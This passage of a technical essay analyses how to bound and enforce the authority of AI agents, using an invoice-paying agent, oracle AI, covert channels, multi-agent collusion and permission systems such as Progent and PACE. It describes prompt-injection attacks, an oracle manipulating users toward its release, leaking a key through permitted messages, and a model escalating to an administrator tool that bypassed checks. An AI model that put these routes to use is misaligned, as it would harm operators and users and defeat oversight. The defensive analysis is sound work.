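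Those definitions describe a single moment. To cover the future, Drossopoulou and colleagues combine the results for every state that the program might reach, which depends on how much one assumes about its behaviour:

$$CA(P, \sigma, o) \subseteq EA(P, \sigma, o) \subseteq BA(B, \sigma, o) \subseteq MA(\sigma, o).$$

$EA$ (eventual authority) is based on the actual program. $BA$ (behavioural authority) is based on a description $B$, such as a specification, that covers at least everything the program can do. $MA$ (maximal authority) allows every run that the rules of the language permit. The less an analyst assumes about the program, the larger the set gets. Miller and Shapiro explain that analysts can reliably rule out an effect outside such a bound, but an effect inside it may or may not be possible. For an AI agent, it makes sense to assume nothing about the model and to use specifications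 for the tools around it.

The definition covers only changes, so an object that merely reads a secret has no authority over it. An operator worried about leaks also has to work out who ends up knowing the secret.

### Computing the authority of an agent

Miller and Shapiro bound authority by tracing which objects can reach which others through permitted messages. An operator can do something similar for an agent. List the effects of its permitted actions, add every effect that other programs and people could produce in response, and repeat until nothing new appears:

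$$A_0 = \text{effects of the permitted actions}, \qquad A_{k+1} = A_k \cup R(A_k).$$

$A_k$ is the set of effects found so far, and $R(A_k)$ contains every effect that some program or person could produce in response to any combination of them. Combinations matter because two effects that are harmless separately may be harmful together. The calculation ends when a step leaves the set unchanged ($A_{k+1} = A_k$), and that final set is the agent's authority.

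Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) showed that someone can design rules that make it undecidable whether a program can ever acquire a given permission, meaning that no algorithm always answers the question. People often cite this result as proof that the question is undecidable in general. Miller and Shapiro call this a misreading, and researchers have proved the question decidable for at least three real systems. If an operator sorts effects into a finite number $N$ of kinds, some detail is lost, but the procedure ends after at most $N$ rounds, since every round except the last adds at least one kind.

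For the invoice agent, suppose that staff pay bills above €500 by hand and take the bank details from the same supplier register.

| Round | New effect | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read invoices and supplier records, change any field of a record, pay a registered supplier up to €500, show any text to any employee | The agent uses its five permissions |
| 1 | Payments of up to €500 to any bank account | The payment program uses the account number that the agent wrote |
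| 1 | Larger payments to any bank account | A clerk pays a genuine bill and copies the same account number |
| 1 | A higher cap, a new supplier on the register, or company information in an outsider's inbox | Staff do what the agent's emails ask |
| 2 | Larger payments to any account without a clerk's help | The agent pays under the higher cap |
| 2 | Unwanted deliveries and further invoices | Suppliers respond to messages that staff forwarded |
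| 3 | Nothing new | |

Together, the permissions to edit supplier records and to pay listed suppliers let the agent pay any bank account, although this isn't written in either one. The agent can also change a supplier's bank details and leave the clerk to make the payment, which is easier to miss because the clerk follows the company's instructions correctly. This second route requires only the edit permission, and the €500 cap doesn't prevent it because the clerk's payment never passes through the enforcement point. An operator could remove both routes by taking bank details off the list of fields that the agent may edit.

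Choosing $R$ takes the most judgement. If the operator assumes that employees might do anything the agent asks, the agent's authority includes everything those employees can do, which is a correct bound but too wide to be useful. The operator might instead rely on a rule that clerks telephone a supplier before paying into a changed account. This rule removes the clerk's row only if the telephone number comes from somewhere the agent can't write. Otherwise the agent, which may edit any field, could change the number so that the clerk calls the thief. Even with a safe number, the clerk becomes part of the trusted base, as does every other person or program whose good behaviour the operator relies on to narrow the agent's authority.

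The result also goes out of date. As Karp says in the thread, your authority changes if the object you invoke changes its behaviour, even though your permission stays the same. For example, if the maker of the payment program adds an option to split a bill between two accounts, the invoice agent's authority could grow without any change to its permitted set.

### A system that only answers questions

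An operator could take away all five tools and let the system only answer questions. Researchers call such a system an oracle. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), an oracle can influence the world only through its user. In the procedure above, an oracle starts with one kind of effect, showing text to a reader, and all its other effects come from what readers do next.

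In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined whether this restriction would make a very capable AI safe. They focused on systems well above human intelligence, whose goals they thought were harder to control than people had expected. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, they considered physical isolation, manipulation of the people who talk to the oracle, and which questions might be safe to ask. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

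An oracle could affect the world through deceit, bribery or blackmail, but also through answers that look ordinary. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes answers that subtly change the world in ways that eventually lead to the oracle's release. In a more everyday case, if a company asked an oracle which supplier to choose and followed its advice, the oracle would have directed the company's money without having permission to make payments.

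Some critics think the restriction misses the main danger. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an earlier essay, argues that a powerful optimiser that doesn't share human values is frightening "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'". The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* page has a related argument that an oracle is already an optimiser with a goal, because something must select the very few correct beliefs from the many it could hold. That seems right, but a system can search for correct answers without also searching for answers that make people do things. Whether it does both depends on its aims, which an operator usually can't verify, so a bound on its authority has to allow for the possibility that it does.

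*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* explicitly assumes that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would eventually lead to its release. The paper mentions informal role-playing experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. These games between people are weak evidence about AI systems, but they suggest that a reader's resolve is an unreliable safeguard.

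One response is to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate anyone. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier proposal for a "counterfactual oracle", which gets a reward only when no human ever sees its answer. The proposal may be useful, but it works by shaping the system's goals, so it isn't a limit enforced from outside.

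"Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety" describes the oracle approach as "only moderately promising" and says it will probably work for a short time at best. The paper proposes studying the approach by giving a chess player an AI adviser that may secretly want the player to lose. The adviser is likely enough to be hostile that always obeying it would be worse than always ignoring it, and the player has to find out whether any policy is better than ignoring it. Chess makes the problem measurable because the adviser can only suggest moves and the result of the game shows how much it achieved.

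Narrower oracles, which answer questions in one field such as mathematics, are more practical. If separate software checks each proof, the reader doesn't have to trust the oracle that the theorem is true. But *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* warns that a larger AI system might exploit architectural flaws in such an oracle to manipulate its user.

### How much a permitted message can carry

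An agent can also misuse its permissions to pass on what it has read. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to keep a running program from leaking information. Suppose a customer gives private data to a service that someone else wrote. Even if the service can't send messages freely, it may have to send its owner a bill, and it can encode some of the customer's data in it. Lampson called this a legitimate channel. Other leaks use storage that both the service and an outside program can reach, or covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

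A short calculation shows how little freedom a leak needs. If a system can choose freely among 8 permitted messages, each choice carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information to anyone who knows the code. A 128-bit cryptographic key has $2^{128}$ possible values, and $n$ messages allow $8^n$ different sequences. The system can therefore transmit the whole key when

$$8^n \geq 2^{128} \iff 3n \geq 128 \iff n \geq 42.67,$$

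so 43 messages are enough. All eight messages could be harmless sentences such as "The report is ready", and a check that compares each one with a list of approved sentences would let every one of them through.

The invoice agent has far more choice than this. Each payment can be any of 50,000 amounts from €0.01 to €500.00, which is about 15.6 bits, so nine payments could carry the key to a supplier who knew the code. If the operator required every amount to match an invoice, the agent could still choose the order of payment. Ten invoices can be paid in 3,628,800 different orders, which is about 21.8 bits, so six batches of ten correct payments could carry the key to anyone who saw their order.

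Lampson thought that an operating system had a surprisingly large but finite number of channels, and that people would have to list and block every one. He doubted that there was a rigorous method for finding every channel in even a moderately complex system. Miller and Shapiro leave covert channels out of their analysis. A calculation of authority that follows only the intended messages will therefore miss some leaks.

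An operator can limit how much information an agent leaks by limiting how often it may repeat an action. If the agent may send only ten messages, each chosen from eight options, they carry at most 30 bits (ignoring their timing), and someone who wants a 128-bit key still has $2^{98}$ values to try. Such limits are much less useful against influence, because a single "yes" carries only one bit but may decide whether someone signs a contract.

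### What a more capable system changes

Two agents with the same permissions in the same company have the same authority, no matter how much they differ in ability. The more capable agent is likely to find more of the effects their permissions allow.

Miller and Shapiro make a similar point about data, describing access to it as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A private key, for example, is just an integer, and access rules can't stop a program from obtaining an integer it can compute.

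The same is true of plans and persuasive text. The invoice agent always had permission to write a new account number into a supplier's record, but a weak model might never connect that edit with the clerk's next payment. The agent was also allowed from the start to send any email that would persuade the finance director to raise the cap.

A trial run can reveal a way to bring about an outcome with the permitted actions, but it can't prove that there is none. If a model never diverts a payment in a thousand test invoices, the operator has learned something about the model but very little about its authority. Those tests are of little use in predicting what a better model would do under the same permitted set, whereas a bound that allowed for every possible request remains valid.

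However, the bound is only as good as the operator's knowledge of the responses. Someone has to notice that clerks copy account numbers from the register before the table can include a row for it. A system that is better than the operator at noticing such responses may find an effect that the operator left out. The operator's best protection is to keep the surroundings simple enough for people to list all the responses.

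### Permissions spread across several agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and then no single list shows the combination. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to analyse such an arrangement before anyone switches it on. It starts by placing the company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments. The distance between two actions, which Parisel calls the blast radius, is

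$$d(a,b) = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $D$ is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and $F$ runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity. For sensitive resources with $F = 1.75$, the distance is about 0.055 within the finance department and 0.219 between finance and engineering. Distinct actions on the same resource have distance zero.

Two agents "meet" if one can write something that the other can read, or if they can communicate directly. A meeting becomes an arrow from $U$ to $V$ in an influence graph when the actions involved are far enough apart. For a shared resource, this means that the largest distance between anything $U$ can write and anything $V$ can read is at least a threshold $\theta$. For direct communication, the calculation covers all of both agents' actions, and Parisel assumes that influence could run either way, since a reply can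 carry a prompt injection. An agent's effective autonomy is then

$$\mathcal{E}(U) = \bigcup_{V \text{ reachable from } U} \mathcal{A}(V),$$

where $\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions assigned to $V$, and $U$ counts as reachable from itself. The formula assumes that an agent could cause anything that the agents it influences are allowed to do. Parisel describes this as a cautious screening rule and does not claim that each arrow gives one agent command over another.

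The analysis checks for three dangerous combinations, called collusion. In the first, an agent that can approve access may influence the agent that uses it. In the second, an agent that wants access may influence the one that approves it. In the third, a chain of influence may connect parts of the company that policy keeps separate. A system satisfies "least autonomy" if it has none of these combinations, if someone has explicitly authorised every arrow, and if no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a chosen budget.

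In Parisel's worked example, one agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to release a resource to the first. With a threshold of 0.21875, neither agent can reach further than that value, so both are within the budget of 0.5 and would pass if reviewed separately. But the graph shows that the requesting agent can influence the decision on its own request, and the analysis flags the pair.

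The calculation takes little computing power, since a company with 100 agents and 50 actions each would need at most about 25 million comparisons to find the distances. Supplying the tree, the sensitivity labels and the list of which approvals control which resources is harder, because the analysis can't correct mistakes in them. Parisel offers only a constructed example and leaves testing the thresholds to future work. The model also doesn't account for the order of actions, and its distances give equal weight to reading a record and deleting it.

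The threshold can hide a risk of fraud in the invoice case. Suppose the company splits the work between one agent that edits the supplier register and another that reads it and makes payments. All their resources are in the finance department, so the distance between their actions can't exceed $2/32 = 0.0625$. At the threshold in Parisel's example, the graph has no arrow between them, and the analysis misses that the first agent can redirect the second one's payments. Distance in the company's organisation chart is a poor guide to harm here, because fraud often requires only two jobs in the same department.

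An operator can lower the threshold to zero. Every meeting then becomes an arrow that someone has to authorise, and the link between the register and the payments comes up for review. The operator could also enter the clerk in the graph as another agent, which would bring in the payments made by hand. Both changes add arrows, each of which people have to judge.

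## Writing the list of permitted actions

The invoice agent could redirect payments because one entry in its permitted set let it edit any field of a supplier record. Deleting the entry would also block edits the agent sometimes needs to make. The operator has to decide which tools the agent gets, which arguments and resources each tool accepts, what amounts are acceptable, how long a permission lasts, and what happens after a refusal.

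### What a rule has to settle

Agents are useful because they can adapt, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools from the start. A shorter list of tools doesn't by itself limit how an agent uses each one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but, by default, don't authorise each call. In such a framework, a payment tool accepts any amount unless the developer adds a check.

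OAuth, the protocol many websites use to let another program act on a user's account, has a similar gap. It grants "scopes", such as permission to send mail. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a kind of operation rather than the particular operation a task requires, so a program that needs to send one email gets permission to send any email.

It is easy to forget to limit how long a permission lasts, because checking each call doesn't reveal the problem. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from keeping permissions minimal over their lifetime. If the invoice agent still holds its payment permission on a day with no invoices, any payment within the cap will pass the check, even though the agent doesn't need the permission that day.

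Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a form of rule that covers most of these choices:

$$E \;\; t \;\; \text{when } \{e_1, \ldots, e_n\}, \;\; \text{fallback } f$$

Here $E$ is "allow" or "forbid", $t$ is a tool, and each $e_i$ is a condition on the tool's arguments, such as a comparison or a text pattern. For each call, the checker collects the rules for that tool and tries the "forbid" rules first. The first rule whose conditions all hold determines whether the call is allowed. If no rule's conditions all hold, the checker blocks the call.

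The fallback $f$ can end the run, ask the user, or send the agent an error message. *Progent* defaults to a message that gives the reason for the refusal and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This lets the agent keep working, but it also encourages the agent to look for another way to get the same effect, which is unwise if the list contains a more powerful tool.

### The invoice agent's new list

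In a similar notation, with an expiry date that *Progent*'s rules don't have, the operator could write:

```
allow read_invoice      when folder == "invoice_inbox"
allow look_up_supplier  when supplier_id in REGISTER
allow edit_supplier     when supplier_id in REGISTER
                        and field in ["contact_name", "postal_address"]
allow pay_supplier      when supplier_id in REGISTER
                        and amount_eur > 0 and amount_eur <= 500
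allow send_email        when to in STAFF_DIRECTORY

otherwise: refuse, and put the invoice in the accounts queue
expires:   at the end of today's batch
```

The agent can no longer change a bank account. It can't change a telephone number either, because clerks may use that number to confirm new bank details. The rule names the fields the agent may edit, so the agent can't edit a field the software's maker adds later, such as one for a second bank account. The lower limit on payments rules out negative amounts, which a poorly written payment program might treat as refunds.

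The list also blocks work that the company wants done:

| Legitimate task | Who has to do it |
|---|---|
| Record a supplier's new bank account | Accounts staff (the old list let the agent do it) |
| Record a supplier's new telephone number | Accounts staff (the old list let the agent do it) |
| Pay a genuine bill for €4,800 | A clerk, as before |
| Pay a new supplier's first bill | The agent, once staff have added the supplier |
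| Ask a supplier about an unclear bill | A colleague, as before |

These rules still allow some bad outcomes. The agent can pay a registered supplier €500 that the company doesn't owe, and it can do so repeatedly, because the rules apply to each call separately. It can also send staff any text. The operator could require each payment to match a purchase order and each email to follow a template, but then the agent couldn't pay an electricity bill that has no purchase order or answer a colleague's question.

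### Writing the list by hand for a role

If an agent has one steady job, someone who knows that job can write a list like this, and others can review it before the agent starts. But the list has to cover everything the role ever involves. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes company agents that hold every tool their role might need, whatever they are doing. An invoice agent that is only answering a question about an old bill can still make payments.

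Handwritten rules can work very well if their author knows which tools to trust. Shi and colleagues tested *Progent* on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, where 70.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Rules written by a language model reduced this to 3.9%, and rules with additional human input reduced it to zero. Most of the attacks that succeeded against the model's rules used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to spot these tools without knowing in advance which ones to trust.

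A simpler list gives a more mixed result. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared many defences on several benchmarks, including MCPTox, which hides attacks in tool descriptions. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, a plain allowlist reduced the attack success rate from 86.9% to 16.3%, but the refusal rate rose from 28% to 56%. With the other two models, the refusal rate stayed below 8%.

People also make mistakes when they write rules, such as the entry that allowed edits to "any field". *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this point about *Progent*'s policies.

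### Deriving the list from the user's request

For assistants that do many different jobs, several systems derive a new list for each task. *Progent* uses a language model to do this. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

1. The policy model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a list that allows one action, a search for Alice's email.
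2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes adding three tools. This widens the list, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, which is "alice". The policy model restricts Slack messages to that name. This narrows the list, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the policy model falls for it and proposes allowing the email tool, that again widens the list, and the approver can refuse.

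*Progent* doesn't ask a language model whether a change widens the list. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect without approval only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

For each tool, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied) checks that every combination of arguments allowed by $P'$ is also allowed by $P$. The list therefore cannot grow between approvals, even if an attacker controls the policy model.

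*Progent* reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o as both agent and policy model, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The approver in this test accepted every proposal, to imitate a careless user. When the first list stayed fixed for the whole run, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first list and every expansion.

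The fixed list did worse than one that the policy model could expand at any time, probably because the initial list has to leave some arguments open, such as a Slack recipient whose name the agent hasn't looked up yet, and later updates fill them in. Only 6% of updates widened the list.

*Progent* did much worse in tests by Li and colleagues. On a benchmark called PASB, between 62.5% and 80% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 85% to 97.5% without a defence. On MCPTox, *Progent* stopped many more attacks, but the refusal rate was between 46% and 78%. Li and colleagues developed a competing system, and their figures count only the most successful group of attacks for each model. Even so, it would be a mistake to expect the 1.0% from AgentDojo elsewhere.

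### Inferring the list from the tools

A list can also come from what the tools' makers have published about them. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start with the OAuth scopes of services such as Gmail and Dropbox. Each scope covers a group of tools, and a scope that supports more tools than another counts as broader. The agent submits a plan of the tools it wants to use, and *MiniScope* looks for the least set of scopes that covers the plan. In outline, it solves

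$$\min \sum_s w_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \,\ni\, t} x_s \geq 1 \ \text{ for every tool } t \text{ in the plan},$$

where $x_s$ is 1 if the agent gets scope $s$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_s$ is larger for more sensitive scopes. *MiniScope* then asks the user to approve any scopes that the agent doesn't already have, and it checks every call against the approved ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on artificial requests for ten real applications. When language models chose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open models only 20–34%. The solver also showed that six existing connections between AI assistants and services had more permissions than they needed. These tests measured how small the permissions were, not how many attacks they stopped, and *MiniScope* does not directly protect against misuse within an approved scope.

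There may also be no single smallest permission that covers a task. Suppose the task needs a tool that looks up invoices. One scope that includes the tool also allows deleting drafts, and another also allows sending email. Neither scope contains the other, so least privilege doesn't favour either, and someone has to judge which extra power is less dangerous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that *MiniScope* settles such cases through its cost model without discussing whether the answer is unique.

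In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. They work from written descriptions and code. One real skill is described as recording periods of focused work and charting them, but it also collects details about the user's computer and sends them out through Telegram, a messaging service.

*SkillScope* maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code, and a language model marks those that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates user requests that would trigger each marked step and runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once as written and once with the step removed. Language models judge whether the request authorised the step and whether the task still succeeds without it. For an action $a$ and request $p$, the step counts as over-privileged if

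$$\neg\,\text{Auth}_p(a) \;\lor\; \text{Unnec}(a, p),$$

that is, if the user didn't authorise it or the task didn't need it.

*SkillScope* found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills in a set of 200 that people had labelled, and wrongly flagged six others. Across 68,312 public skills, it flagged 6,590, or almost one in ten. It also rewrites skills so that an excess step runs only when the task calls for it. In tests, this reduced such steps by 88.56% while every legitimate task still succeeded. But the rewritten condition is part of the skill's instructions, and the agent's language model decides whether it applies. A company that wants an external limit could use *SkillScope*'s findings to draft a list of permitted actions and have separate software enforce it.

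### Whether a derived list is still external and fixed

If a language model writes the list, the operator has to trust that model to write a good one. Whether an attacker can change the list depends mostly on what the model reads while writing it and whether anything the model reads later can widen it.

*Progent*'s first list is fairly safe from attackers' text because the policy model writes it before seeing any documents. Later updates use text that an attacker may have written, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that this could lead *Progent* to relax its limits. The solver detects every expansion, but that helps only if the approver refuses the bad ones. The first list is a fixed upper limit if expansions are automatically refused, but if they are automatically approved, an attacker who fools the policy model can widen the list, so it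 is neither external nor fixed.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets an upper limit on authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Sub-agents can receive only part of that authority. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, has one language model write a short program from the user's request. Another model handles untrusted text but cannot change the program's steps.

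*PACE* uses ordinary software, with no language model, to turn the user's authenticated request into a grant that limits purpose, resources, arguments, budget, expiry and delegation. When the agent proposes a call, *PACE* freezes the arguments, determines what effects the call would have, and traces whether untrusted text or private data influenced the call. It checks the effects against the grant, then allows, changes or blocks the call and records the outcome for the next check.

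Li and colleagues compared *PACE* with CaMeL on AgentDojo. Each cell shows the success rate of the most successful group of attacks, followed by the agent's score on ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% / 62.6% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 100% / 73.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.3% / 35.1% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 36.1% / 57.0% |
| *PACE* | 0.0% / 59.7% | 5.1% / 75.3% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

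The drop in usefulness with CaMeL is larger than *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) would suggest, since that paper describes the loss on the same benchmark as comparatively modest. *PACE*'s figures also need some caution. Li and colleagues did part of the work by hand, preparing policies and tool descriptions for each benchmark in advance. They also proved their guarantees for a strict version of *PACE* but tested a looser one, which can let through some reversible, low-impact calls that the user hasn't authorised.

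All these designs assume that the user's request is trustworthy. Shi and colleagues assume this outright, whereas Zhu and colleagues note that users sometimes paste text from web pages into their requests. If the pasted text contains an attack, the list derived from the request may permit that attack from the start.

A handwritten list can limit the damage. The operator writes a maximum grant, the widest permitted set they have approved, and the system allows a call only if both lists do:

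$$A_{\text{run}} = A(P_{\text{hand}}) \cap A(P_{\text{task}}).$$

*Progent* has handwritten "generic policies" for this purpose, but in the algorithm as Shi and colleagues write it, a call that matches no generic rule passes to the task's list, which may allow it. If the generic policy allows payments up to €500 and doesn't mention larger ones, a bad task list could let through a payment of €4,800. This contradicts their statement that the combined policy never allows more than the generic one. An operator who wants a firm upper limit in *Progent* has to write explicit "forbid" rules. With the intersection above, by contrast, the language model can't exceed the operator's limits, even if it chooses badly within them.

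### When the list is too wide

An agent doesn't necessarily choose the least powerful tool on its list. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this on 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and education. Each task came with six tools that could each complete it, three of which had more power than necessary. The first call to each of the less powerful tools failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeded. The agent had five turns.

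Six of the eleven models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 more after trying one weaker tool and in another 35 after trying two. In one task, a small model had to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned an error with an instruction to retry, but the model switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual checks.

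These rates describe agents under some pressure, because every weaker tool failed at first. Developers have since released stronger models. Human reviewers also removed tasks where it wasn't clear which tool had more privilege, so the results don't cover cases where even a careful person would hesitate.

General safety training didn't help much. AgentAlign training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7% on a separate test, but the model's use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For Ministral-8B, another small model, that rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Instructions to prefer weaker tools and retry them before escalating reduced the rate, but they became less effective once tools had failed. Training aimed at this behaviour worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with almost no loss of general ability.

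A check on each call would not have prevented any of this, because the agents were allowed to use all six tools. The operator can solve the problem more simply by leaving the administrator's tool off the list. Then a model that gives up on the enrolment tool can at worst fail to enrol the student.

### Showing the agent fewer tools

Some tools are needed for one step of a task but dangerous during the rest. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) propose hiding each risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted source has confirmed that the agent may use it. For example, their system hides the email tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The software also has to reject calls to hidden tools, because an agent could guess a tool's name and call it.

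The system plans a route to the user's goal and gives each possible route $\pi$ a score, where lower is better:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \pi} \text{risk}(i).$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of step $i$, which is 1 in the experiments. Each step has a risk of 0, 1 or 4, and the operator chooses $\lambda$. A single high-risk step adds $4\lambda$ to the score, so the system accepts a safe route up to $4\lambda$ steps longer to avoid it.

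In a simulation with 100 tools, an agent that obeyed every injected instruction carried out all of the attacks when it could see every tool, 25% when it saw only the tools needed for its next step, and none when the risk rule was also applied. Iyer and Babu repeated the last two conditions with seven real language models and got the same figures for each. This suggests that the result depends on which tools the filter shows, not on the models' judgement.

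The protection fails if the system accepts text from a document as confirmation. It also doesn't limit how the agent uses a tool once the tool is visible. If a genuine task requires sending an email, an attacker could still try to change the recipient, so the operator also needs to limit the tool's arguments.

### When the list is too narrow

A badly chosen setting can also stop legitimate work. With $\lambda = 0.5$, Iyer and Babu's system still stopped every attack, but it failed half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. The penalty was too small to make the planner choose the route with the confirmation step, so the planner chose the shortcut. The system then withheld the tool that the shortcut needed. With $\lambda = 2$, all the tasks succeeded.

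Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested the parts of *PACE* separately on 1,167 cases. The part that blocks calls influenced by untrusted text stopped every AgentDojo attack by itself, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%. The complete system raised this to 67.2%. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the complete system halved the completion rate in these cases, from 66.7% to 33.3%, although it reduced it by less than three percentage points on the full benchmark. CaMeL completed almost no AgentDyn tasks with any of the three models.

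Asking a person for approval whenever the list lacks a needed action shifts the burden to that person. In *MiniScope*'s simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system had to ask for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. People who see that many requests may stop reading them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

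### Tasks with no adequate list

A general-purpose agent in effect writes a new program for each task, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, so nobody can analyse its program to see which permissions it needs. The list has to come from the user's request, which often leaves out important details. When the user adds a second request, the operator could clear the agent's memory and derive a new list. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned.

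The list can be hard to write when a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's email. Nobody knows which tools the agent needs until it reads the email, and any list based on the email's contents depends on text that an attacker might have written. A better policy language wouldn't solve this, because the user has let whoever wrote the email choose the tasks.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends designs that deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" in exchange for better security. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage on his blog.

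Another reply is that if nobody can write an adequate list for a task, an agent shouldn't do the task unattended. This seems right for actions that are hard to undo. The agent can read, search and draft by itself, and a person can approve each payment, deletion or message to an outsider. *Progent*'s results partly support this, since human review stopped every attack and few updates needed approval. However, a reviewer in an experiment is probably more careful than a tired employee. Supervision also takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

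An agent can still work unattended on an open-ended task if its authority is so limited that even a broad list of permitted actions allows little harm. A coding agent could work all night on a disposable copy of a company's software, with no network connection and no passwords, and make any changes to that copy. In the morning, a programmer would decide which changes to keep.

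## Placing the check where the system cannot go round it

A coding agent that works overnight on a disposable copy of a company's software is harmless only if software or hardware blocks its access to the network. A line in a policy file that reads "no network" can't do this by itself. The position of the blocking software or hardware determines which actions it can detect.

### Six places for a check

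| Place | What it sees | What it misses | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The task and the documents, in plain language | Nothing in principle, but it can't stop an action | The model |
| The program that runs the agent | Each tool call, its arguments and the conversation | What a tool does once it has started | That program, and a barrier that keeps the agent's code out of it |
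| A proxy in front of the tools | Each request and reply that passes through it | Traffic on other routes, and encrypted contents it can't open | The proxy, the records it consults, and network rules that leave no other route |
| The operating system | Files, programs and connections, including those of programs that a tool launches | What a request means to the service that receives it | The system's core, called the kernel, and the rules loaded into it |
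| The holder of the credentials | Each request that needs a password or access token | Actions that need no credential | The holder, and a service that refuses requests without the credential |
| Separate hardware | The requests sent to it | Whatever the agent does without it | The chip, its built-in software and the program that does the checking |

A prompt can cover matters that no software rule can, such as tone. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, classified 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. About 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style. An operating system could enforce about 45%, and the remaining 38% required reading the contents of files. But prompts and training only influence the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one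 benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

The program that runs the agent, often called the harness, can check each tool call before it happens. This is enough for the invoice agent, whose five tools each do one narrow thing. But a coding agent usually has a tool that runs any command, and the harness can check the command but not everything the resulting program does.

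Zheng and colleagues measured this gap using 38 rules from real projects. For each rule, they had an agent produce five records of realistic work, three of which broke the rule. Checks on tool calls detected 34–40% of the 114 violations, while the group's own system, which works in the operating system's kernel, detected 77%. The systems did about equally well when a tool call broke the rule directly, but the tool-call checks detected almost nothing when the forbidden effect happened inside another program. Many of the kernel system's misses came from rules that a language model had translated too narrowly. After one revision based on those misses, it detected 95%, though this figure probably overstates its performance because the revision was made knowing which violations it had missed.

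Enforcement in the operating system also misses some harmful actions. If the invoice agent pays a bill, the kernel can detect an encrypted connection to the bank but cannot read the amount. In another test, agents carried out 361 workplace tasks designed to lead to harm. Without enforcement, they did harm in 106 of them, and the kernel system stopped 78 of those. The 28 it missed included harmful messages and changes made inside a database or file service. An operator therefore needs to enforce each rule where the relevant facts are visible. The €500 cap belongs at the proxy or in the harness, and limits on files and connections belong in the operating system.

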